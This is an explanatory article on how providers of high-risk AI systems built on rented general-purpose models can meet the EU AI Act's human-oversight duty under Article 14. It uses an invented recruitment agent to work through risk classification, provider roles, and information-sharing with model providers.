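# Designing human oversight into high-risk AI systems built on general-purpose models under the EU AI Act

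## What Article 14 requires and of whom

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to risk. It bans some practices, sets detailed requirements that high-risk systems must meet before they reach the market, imposes only transparency duties on some other systems, and places no duties on the rest. Human oversight is one of the high-risk requirements. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can follow what it is doing, overrule it and stop it.

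The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose AI models, the class that includes large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline, 2025). A company that builds a high-risk system today may well rent a model that another company made, hosts and updates, instead of training its own. It can also let the resulting system take many steps without human approval. Article 14 has no special rule for this arrangement. The company that puts its name on the system owes the full design duty, including for the behaviour of a component it did not make and whose internals it cannot inspect.

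### Models, systems and the people around them

The Act regulates models and systems separately, and Article 14 applies to systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different applications. On its own, a language model of this kind takes in text and returns text. It becomes part of an AI system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface, standing instructions, databases, and connections to other software.

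A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer sets these numbers by training the network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, repeatedly adjusting them to improve its predictions. Further training makes the model follow instructions. During training, nobody writes rules for tasks such as judging a CV.

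An agent runs such a model in a loop. Software sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a request, for example to open a file or send an email. The software carries out each request without a person approving it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model signals that the task is finished or the software stops it.

The Act does not define agents. In the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission observes that people use the term for different kinds of artefact, but that there is broad agreement on a minimum: an agent takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. It will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it will usually have an interface, and the Act treats an interface as a component of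 a system. So the ordinary rules for systems apply, Article 14 among them if the agent is high-risk. (The Commission also describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.)

The Act uses "provider" for both the company behind a model and the company behind a system. Here, "model provider" means the company that develops the general-purpose model and places it on the market. "System provider" means the company that places the high-risk system on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name or trademark. The Act also calls this company a downstream provider because it integrates a model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority, and the overseer is a person whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. Article 3 does not define the overseer, although most of Article 14 is about what that person must be able to do.

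The figures in this example are invented. A software company rents access to a large language model, builds a recruitment agent on it, and sells the agent to an employer. The software company is the system provider, the employer is the deployer, and the recruiters assigned to oversee the agent are the overseers. The agent reads 4,000 applications a month, or 200 per working day. Each application is one run of 15 steps, which include opening the CV, comparing it with the job description, ranking the candidate, and booking an interview or sending a rejection. The agent gets 4% of its recommendations wrong, for example by turning down a suitable candidate or inviting an unsuitable one. Each working day therefore involves 3,000 steps and about eight wrong recommendations. A single overseer who tried to watch every step as it happened would have under ten seconds for each, even working eight hours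 without a break.

The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, and Mondaq (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 count screening applications and ranking candidates as part of recruitment.

### The wording, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, sets the general standard. The provider must design and develop the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Because oversight must be effective, a hiring system falls short if its screen gives the recruiter whom the employer named as overseer no real chance of catching a bad rejection, even if the recruiter watches it all day.

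Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular where those risks persist after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, logging and accuracy. A provider therefore can't offer oversight as a substitute for building a system that works. The paragraph covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3 defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A plausible example is an employer that bought the agent to sort applicants for warehouse jobs and then used it to pick existing staff for promotion.

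Article 14(3) requires oversight measures commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Before release, the provider must build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures appropriate for the deployer to implement, or do both. In the recruitment example, the provider could build in software that holds every rejection until a recruiter permits it. The employer would implement a rule that no recruiter supervises the agent for more than two hours at a stretch, since only the employer draws up the rota. In both cases the provider has to identify the measure and cannot leave the employer to work out what oversight the agent needs.

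*Recital 73*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, adds some detail on built-in measures. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, measures should, where appropriate, guarantee operational constraints that the system itself cannot override, and the system should, as appropriate, include mechanisms that help the overseer decide if, when and how to intervene. For an agent built on a language model, an instruction never to reject anyone without approval is a weak constraint, because the model may fail to follow it. If the email software blocks any rejection that a recruiter hasn't approved, and the agent has no other way to send one, the constraint holds whatever text the model produces.

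Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable overseers to do:

- (a) Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, which includes detecting and dealing with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A recruiter would need to know that the agent handles foreign qualifications badly, if it does, and would need some way to notice that the share of rejections had doubled since Monday.
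- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely, or rely too much, on a system's output. The text singles out systems that supply recommendations for people to decide on, and a ranked list of candidates is exactly that. Note that the duty concerns awareness. Point (b) does not require the provider to make the tendency disappear.
- (c) Correctly interpret the output, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. If the agent gives a candidate 71 out of 100, the recruiter has to be able to find out what the 71 measures: the odds of doing well in the job, or only the overlap between the CV and the advertisement.
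- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. That is easy with a ranking, where the recruiter moves the candidate up. It is a good deal harder with a rejection that the candidate read an hour ago.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Suppose the agent has cancelled one candidate's interview slot to make room for another and has told neither of them. Cutting the power at that moment stops the agent, but the state it leaves is not a safe one.

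(Article 14(5) adds a rule on double verification for remote biometric identification, which has no bearing on other kinds of system.)

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" precede all five points and adjust how much the provider must do under each. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) ties them in particular to the findings of the risk management process that the Act requires of every provider of a high-risk system. On that reading, a provider that wants to offer overseers less under some point must justify this from its own risk analysis, and inconvenience is not sufficient grounds. A separate limit, "when technically feasible", appears in Article 14(3), where it qualifies the measures that the provider builds in, but not in the list of five capabilities.

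*AI Agents Under EU Law* also makes the stronger claim that Article 14 requires a graduated decision about the form of oversight for each instance of an agent's activity, and that no existing infrastructure for enforcing rules at run time can deliver this. The wording of the Article seems less strict. Article 14(3) requires oversight to match the risks, autonomy and context of the system, and does not mention single instances. A provider that sets fixed rules by type of action, such as requiring a recruiter to review every rejection but no calendar look-ups, could reasonably argue that it complies, provided that the rules reflect the risks.

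### How much the deployer has to do

Article 16(a), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* page, makes the provider responsible for ensuring that its system meets all the requirements in the part of the Act that contains Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use and monitor the system according to its instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own resources when implementing the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

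*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that these duties are thin, because the general obligation to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and the monitoring duty amounts to passive observation, plus suspension when risks arise. This seems right about monitoring but a little unfair to Article 26 as a whole, since an overseer with real competence and the authority to say no does more than observe. The point about complex mechanisms matters more to a system provider. If the software company doesn't build the hold on rejections and instead writes in the manual that the employer should arrange one, it is relying on the employer to produce software that the employer may have no clear duty to produce. The deployer can sensibly handle rotas, training and staffing, but the company that builds the system should, where feasible, provide anything that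 has to happen inside it.

### Four difficulties

Article 14 would be demanding for any complex software. An agent built on another provider's language model adds four difficulties: the model is opaque, its provider changes it, the agent acts in many steps, and the system provider depends on the model provider.

These models are opaque because of how developers make them. The reasons for an output are spread over billions of numbers, and neither the software company nor the recruiter can tell from them why one candidate ranks below another. Recital 37 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act last July, lists unpredictable model behaviour and lack of transparency among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Opacity most affects the capabilities in points (a) and (c), understanding the system and interpreting its output.

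Upstream updates are changes that the model provider makes to the model it hosts. They can change how the recruitment agent behaves even when the software company has changed nothing. The agent's 4% error rate applies only to the version of the model with which it was measured. After an update, the true rate might be 2% or 9%, and the description of the agent's limits that the recruiters learned from may be out of date, without anyone at the employer having reason to suspect it.

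Oversight in which a person looks at an output and then decides is weaker when an AI system acts in many steps. If the system misreads a date in the third step, the error can affect every later step, and a rejection letter may have gone out by the fifteenth. *Regulating AI Agents* focuses its main criticism of Article 14(4) on this problem. It calls the Article's list of measures naive for assuming that a provider can make the relevant behaviour understandable to overseers in real time and that halting or reversing an agent's actions is technically feasible. These assumptions are plainly naive for some actions, such as sending a letter, which can't be reversed. But the provider has some choice over how many such actions an agent can take without a person, so *Regulating AI Agents* probably overstates how hopeless the provider's position is.

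*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws a more constructive conclusion from a similar worry. It argues that if reactive oversight alone is not effective enough, Article 14's effectiveness requirement obliges providers to design for anticipatory oversight too. That condition seems easily met in the recruitment example, where there are 3,000 steps a day and under ten seconds for each.

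The software company owes the Article 14 duty, but the model provider, which does not, holds much of the information the software company needs (what went into the model, where the model is known to fail, when the next version arrives). The Act addresses this through a written agreement under Article 25(4), in which the two companies specify the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply. A small software company may struggle to get all of this from a large model provider.

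### When the duty applies

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III to the Act, including the recruitment agent. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is a product covered by EU product legislation, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one. According to recital 40, the legislature postponed the requirements because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities.

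The amendments to the AI Act did not change the text of Article 14. They skip from Article 11 to Article 17, and the European Commission's consolidated version as at 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to Article 14. They did change how far the article applies to AI in products. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission may limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Machinery has also joined cars and aircraft in a group of products to which Article 14 does not apply directly, and sectoral law is to take up the AI requirements for that group instead. Neither change affects Annex III uses such as recruitment.

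The amending regulation mentions agents but does not define them. A new Annex XIV lists the types of AI system that assessment bodies can apply to assess, and it places "Agentic AI" under a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

Under the amended Article 111(2), if a system is already on the market when the requirements start to apply, the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to its providers and deployers only if its design changes significantly from that date on. (For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) According to Recital 39, the exemption covers a type and model of system once a single unit has lawfully reached the market, for as long as the design remains unchanged. The software company could therefore release its agent in November 2027 and, in principle, have no obligations under Article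 14 for years. Planning on this would be unwise, because the underlying model belongs to someone else, and the company may have to redesign the agent when the model provider withdraws the version it was built on.

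## Settling whether the system is high-risk and who its provider is

Article 14 binds a company only if the system is high-risk and the company is its provider, so the company should settle both points before it designs any oversight. It should classify the system first, because who counts as the provider can depend on whether the system was already high-risk when somebody else sold it. If the company has trained the underlying model further, it also has to check whether it has become a model provider, which would add separate duties.

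### Whether the intended purpose is high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended purpose. The product route covers regulated products and their safety components, but only if the product (a lift, for instance) needs a third-party conformity assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". Under recital 7, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system that stops the lift doors when it detects a trapped hand would qualify, but a voice assistant that tells passengers where the canteen is would not, even though it operates inside a regulated product.

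The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. It clearly covers the recruitment agent.

The fullest guidance on these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by October, so the wording could still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

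According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk even if a recruiter takes the final decision. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it has no effect on whether the system falls under Annex III. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a provider can't use that oversight to avoid the classification. One of the draft's examples is a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who remain free to override it. The Commission classifies the tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the recruiters' decisions.

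### When a general tool counts as high-risk

A general assistant's purpose is less obvious than a recruitment agent's because the assistant can do many different tasks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because people could use them for a purpose listed in Annex III.

For the European Commission, this depends on how the provider presents the tool. If the provider's materials describe it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use only in the terms of service is not enough. If the terms forbid recruitment but the sales video shows the assistant ranking CVs, the system is high-risk. The provider has to state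 the limits clearly, concretely and consistently across its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documentation.

This is a rather bold reading. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends and excludes reasonably foreseeable misuse, whereas the draft treats a provider's silence about a foreseeable use as close to intention. A company that sells a writing assistant could fairly object that it never meant anyone to choose employees with it. But the definition also counts sales material and statements, and a company that advertises a tool for any office task has more or less stated that sifting CVs is one of them. The Commission's approach also stops vendors from earning money on high-risk uses while leaving all the legal duties to their customers through a line in the small print. A provider that wants to keep a general tool out of the high-risk category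 should probably write its exclusions as though this part of the draft will be kept, since rewriting some sales pages costs little.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that have no material influence on decisions. A provider can claim the exemption if the system is intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
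- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

Meeting one of these four conditions is enough, but the European Commission interprets them all narrowly, and a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a personal aspect of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. The recruitment agent profiles candidates when it ranks them by how well they suit a job. It also would not qualify as a preparatory system, because the Commission regards a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case as decisive. Human involvement can matter at this stage only as evidence that the system's task is as minor as the provider claims.

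Several of the agent's 15 steps would qualify for the exemption if a separate system performed them. The draft exempts a system that schedules interviews, one that checks professional accreditations against an official register, and one that organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database. But selling four small agents instead of one large one would not by itself let the software company claim the exemption for the three that don't rank, because the Commission assesses linked agents as a whole if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. A component can stay exempt only if it is separable and does not feed into the examination of individual cases.

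A scheduler that an employer buys separately, and that books whichever candidates the recruiters choose, would still be exempt. The exemption is less clear if the scheduler takes names directly from the ranking agent. One paragraph of the draft withholds the exemption from any system that is part of an interconnected agentic system, while another applies the rule only where the linked actions together serve the high-risk purpose. The first reading is more cautious and also more useful for oversight, because a scheduler that acts automatically on a bad ranking carries the error into its bookings.

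A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before release, including why the system does no profiling, and must register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### Who the provider is

The provider of a high-risk system is normally the company that markets it or puts it into service under its own name. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*, a company can be the provider even if it did not write the software and does not charge for it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company can be the provider of a system it never sells.

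Article 25(1) can then transfer the role. As the European Commission summarises it, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party may become subject to the provider's obligations if it does one of three things:

- (a) It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A staffing agency that resells the recruitment agent under its own brand would be an example, although the companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract.
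- (b) It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. Roughly, this means a change that the conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An employer that reconfigures the recruitment agent to choose staff for promotion may well fall under this point.
- (c) It modifies the intended purpose of a system that has not been classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose system, in such a way that the system becomes high-risk.

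Point (c) matters most for systems built on language models. Suppose a firm sells an agent builder, a tool that lets customers assemble agents from written instructions and prebuilt connections to email and calendars. The firm markets it for sales reports and travel bookings, and excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A customer then uses it to build an agent that rejects job applicants. The customer becomes the provider, with the full Article 14 duty, because it gave the tool a high-risk purpose, even if nobody there wrote any code.

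If the firm instead offers a template for screening CVs, it is already the provider of a high-risk system under the draft guidelines, because the tool had a high-risk purpose from the start. A customer who uses the template as supplied is a deployer.

The provider is harder to identify when a vendor advertised its tool for everything, making it high-risk by the draft's test, but never classified it as high-risk. Point (c) refers to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", which could mean the vendor's own label or the correct legal status. Under the first reading, the customer who screens CVs with the tool becomes the provider, while under the second the vendor was the provider all along. The second reading seems better, since otherwise a vendor could shed its duties by misclassifying its own product, but the draft doesn't settle this. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines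 on Article 25, which it planned to develop in 2026 according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). No draft of them seems to have appeared.

### What the original provider has to hand over

Under Article 25(2), the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system once the role transfers under Article 25(1). It must still cooperate closely with the new provider, make the necessary information available, and give the technical access and other assistance that the new provider can reasonably expect, especially for the conformity assessment. For the agent builder, that could include describing known failures, documenting the logs, and giving access to the function that halts a run.

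None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A consistent exclusion is therefore doubly valuable to a vendor. It keeps the tool out of the high-risk category, and it frees the vendor from helping a customer who ignores it. That customer acquires all the duties of a provider and has no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them. (The written agreements required by Article 25(4) are a separate matter. CERRE, a think tank on regulation, notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that this provision covers any third party supplying an AI system, tools or services.)

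A vendor should not gain these benefits from an exclusion that its own marketing contradicts. Under the draft's approach, such a vendor was the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and a customer who uses the tool as advertised has not changed its purpose.

### Whether fine-tuning makes the company a model provider

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as past applications and the recruiters' decisions on them. This changes the numbers inside the model, so a company that fine-tunes one might seem to have made a new general-purpose model and to have taken on the documentation and copyright duties that the Act imposes on model providers.

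Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model counts as a model provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A company that doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it should use as the threshold a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

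Fine-tuning the recruitment agent takes far less computation than either figure. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) that the model processes. Suppose the software company fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 50,000 past applications of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times. The model then processes 300 million tokens, which takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The lower of the two fallback thresholds, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is roughly 185 times as large.

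The Commission expects few current modifications to make the company that modifies a general-purpose model a model provider, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), though whether a change is significant enough is decided case by case. A company that does become a provider this way has a model provider's duties only for its modification, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025).

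(There is some confusion about the date of these guidelines. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. Orrick and Technology's Legal Edge described the one-third threshold in the summer of 2025, so the later dates are probably slips and not signs of a revision.)

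A company can also acquire the model duties without fine-tuning. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the model's developer keeps these duties unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. If it has, the duties pass to the company that brings the model into the EU inside its own system, so the software company should read the model's licence before building. The software company's Article 14 duty is the same in either case, because it comes from providing the system.

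### Three ways to end up with a recruitment agent

The software company in the running example sells the agent under its own name, so it meets the ordinary definition of a provider of a high-risk system, and Article 25 is not needed to make it one. The employer is the deployer unless it rebrands or substantially modifies the agent.

Now suppose the employer rents the same model and has its own developers build the same agent for its own recruiters. The employer doesn't place the agent on the market, but it puts it into service under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer. It has to design the oversight as well as staff it. Hiring a contractor to write the software would not change this, because the definition of a provider includes a company that has a system developed. An employer could easily miss this, since it has no customers for the agent and may not think of itself as a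 software provider.

In the last case, the employer builds nothing. A recruiter uploads 200 CVs to a general assistant and types a request. Producing a table of degrees in standard categories is the kind of descriptive work that the Commission may accept as preparatory, but picking the ten best candidates means evaluating people, which is a high-risk use. Who the provider is then depends on the vendor's materials. If the vendor promotes the assistant for all office work without consistent exclusions, the vendor is the provider under the draft's approach and must design the assistant so that its customers can oversee it. If the vendor has consistently excluded recruitment, point (c) probably makes the employer the provider, with no claim to help under Article 25(2).

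The employer could argue that it has only misused the assistant, not modified it. That argument has some force if one recruiter was experimenting, but it is much weaker once the employer writes standing instructions for the assistant, connects it to the applications inbox and tells recruiters to work from the resulting lists. By then the employer is responsible for designing the system to meet Article 14, yet the screen, logs and stop control belong to another company and the employer may be unable to change them. It would do better to limit the assistant to descriptive tasks, or to buy or build a system meant for recruitment.

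## Getting information and cooperation from the model provider

The Act gives the software company two legal ways to get information from the model provider, such as how the model performed in tests and when a new version will replace it. Article 53(1)(b) requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build on those models. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, providers have until August 2027 to comply. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the two companies. For the recruitment agent, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

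### Documentation that the model provider owes

Under Article 53(1)(b), a model provider must draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to integrate the model into their systems. The software company can therefore ask for the documentation before it commits to a model. The documentation must give the company a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act.

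The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* page reproduces the list of the documentation's minimum contents. The documentation must include a general description of the model: its intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits, the usage policy, the release date, the methods of distribution, the architecture and number of parameters, the format of inputs and outputs, the licence, and how the model works with outside software and hardware. It must also cover the technical means of integrating the model, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data and how the model provider selected it.

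Most of this information would help an engineer connect the agent to the model, but little of it would help a recruiter notice a bad ranking. Annex XII has no entry for error rates, known failures or changes in behaviour. The software company could argue that it is entitled to more, because the documentation has to enable it to comply with the Act, including Article 14. That argument seems right for general weaknesses, such as a tendency to misread dates in long documents. It is weaker for anything specific to hiring, since a model provider with thousands of customers can't document every use of the model. The Commission could add entries to the list by delegated act under Article 53(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, but the Digital Omnibus left the list unchanged.

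The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes the duty more concrete. Model providers can voluntarily sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Model Documentation Form marks each entry as meant for the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models), for national authorities or for downstream providers. Signatories commit to giving downstream providers the entries meant for them. If downstream providers need more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, signatories must answer their requests within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. CERRE calls the form a natural starting point but notes that high-risk systems may need additional information, because the form applies to all general-purpose models.

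The 14-day limit binds only companies that signed the relevant chapter of the Code. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 53(1)(b) still binds both companies, but it sets no deadline for answering questions.

If a model provider ignores its duty to inform downstream providers, the software company can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2). The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that such complaints can allege breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which include that duty. The company must give its reasons, describe the facts and identify the provisions concerned. An investigation would probably take longer than any release schedule allows, so the company may gain more from threatening to complain than from complaining.

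### The written agreement

Article 25(4) covers practical help as well as documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the two parties must specify in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the system provider needs in order to comply fully with the Act. What they agree has to reflect the generally recognised state of the art.

The earlier wording of Article 25(4), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, applied to suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, but did not mention models. Only the open-source exception implied that a model counts as a supplied component. It exempts suppliers who publish their tools or components under an open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model, and there would be no reason to exclude those models if the main rule did not cover them. The Digital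 Omnibus made this inference unnecessary by adding "AI model" to the main rule. The exception has not changed, so a company that publishes a general-purpose model under an open-source licence still has duties under Article 25(4).

The change came late. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note on the final negotiations, lists the Article 25 changes among provisions that were outside every institution's negotiating mandate. None of the amending regulation's 47 recitals explains the changes, so companies have little guidance for interpreting the new text.

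The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds Article 25(2) and (4) to the duties whose breach can lead to a fine under Article 99(4). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. That is €600 million for a model provider with a turnover of €20 billion, and €60,000 for a software company with a turnover of €2 million. The duty to have an agreement falls on both companies, so either could be fined for breaching it.

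The Commission's complaints channel covers only Articles 53 to 55, so the software company cannot use it to complain about a refusal to sign such an agreement. The company would instead complain to a national market surveillance authority under Article 85, which is open to anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act.

### What counts as necessary

Article 25(4) does not list what the agreement must contain. CERRE proposes requiring suppliers to provide at least everything relevant to compliance that the system provider cannot reasonably obtain itself. A request should relate to a specific duty under the Act, and the more a component shapes the system's risks, the more the system provider may ask about it. This test suits the recruitment agent because the model does the ranking, so it affects the risks far more than, for example, the software that formats the emails.

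CERRE also proposes two limits on the duty, neither of which is in the text of Article 25(4). The first would apply the duty only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider concerning the high-risk system. The second would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they knew of such a use and had accepted it. CERRE's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and Microsoft sells access to models. The direct-contract limit is sensible for a website that the agent happens to consult during a run, because the site's owner doesn't know that the agent exists. It is less convincing for a model provider that sells through a cloud company, because it would exempt the model provider, which knows the most about the model.

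Many system providers rent models through a cloud company. CERRE suggests that information should then pass along the chain of contracts, with the cloud company obtaining whatever the system provider needs from the model provider. But Article 25(4) mentions only the relationship between the system provider and its suppliers, and CERRE concedes that the article largely does not address contracts further up the chain. A system provider that rents a model this way should get the cloud company to promise that it has matching terms with the model provider. It can also request the Article 53(1)(b) documentation directly from the model provider, because that right does not depend on which company it pays.

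Trade secrets limit both duties. Article 53(1)(b) is expressly subject to their protection. Article 25(5) also protects them, but it refers to paragraphs 2 and 3, not paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting error, because paragraph 3 does not require anyone to share anything. CERRE points out that recital 88 fills the gap by providing that suppliers' cooperation should not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. According to CERRE, this protection could cover source code, internal documentation and the model's weights, which are its billions of adjustable numbers.

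For Article 14, the limit should matter less than model providers may claim. Recruiters don't need the weights, and a warning that a new version will arrive on 1 March doesn't reveal how that version works. Detailed test results are more sensitive. The software company could offer a confidentiality agreement, or the two companies could appoint an independent expert to examine the results and confirm the relevant points. CERRE thinks a contract could provide for such an expert. It also suggests that a supplier could give its most sensitive information to an authority instead, but acknowledges that Article 25(4) doesn't currently provide for this.

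### What Article 14 requires beyond Annex XII

CERRE identifies information that suppliers might share for several of the Act's requirements, including accuracy and record-keeping, but leaves human oversight to future work. The table identifies such information for the five capabilities in Article 14(4), using the recruitment agent as the example. The missing items include reasoning text and token probabilities. Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what a model writes as its reasoning before it answers or acts. Token probabilities are the numbers a model calculates for each possible next fragment of text before one is chosen.

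| What overseers must be able to do | What Annex XII supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it | Intended tasks, suitable kinds of system, usage policy, maximum input size, type and origin of training data | Known failures, error rates for screening applications, notice of changes in behaviour |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Nothing directly | Evidence of how often the model is wrong while sounding certain |
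| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Format of the output | Reasoning text, token probabilities |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | How the model works with outside software | A record of the model version behind each output, so that recruiters can find the decisions that a fault affected |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Technical means of integrating the model | A way to cancel running jobs, and a description of what a cancelled job leaves behind |

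By CERRE's test, the software company has a strong claim to some of these items and almost none to others.

The software company has little claim to get error rates for screening job applications from the model provider. The provider probably doesn't know them, since they depend on the agent's instructions, its other software and the jobs on offer. The software company can measure them itself. If the true error rate is about 4%, estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01² ≈ 1,475 applications for which somebody has established the right answer. A small team can do this in a few weeks without outside help. The company can use the same applications to measure how often the model is wrong while sounding certain. The model provider should share what it knows about the model's general weaknesses, so that the software company knows which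 cases to include.

By contrast, the software company depends on the model provider for notice of changes in behaviour, because only the provider knows in advance that the model will change. The company could repeat its test every week, but if an update on Monday morning raises the error rate from 4% to 9% and the test catches it on Friday evening, the agent may already have processed 1,000 applications and made about 90 wrong recommendations instead of 40. CERRE recommends more generally that suppliers send out information unprompted wherever the recipient may not know it exists, as with an update.

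Whether the software company needs a way to cancel running jobs depends on where the agent runs. If the company runs the loop on its own servers, it can stop the agent without the model provider's help by not making the next call to the model. If it hands the whole task to the model provider's servers, which then open files and send emails until they finish, only the model provider can stop the run, so a documented cancel function is clearly necessary for point (e). The company can avoid depending on one if it runs the loop and every tool that changes anything on its own servers.

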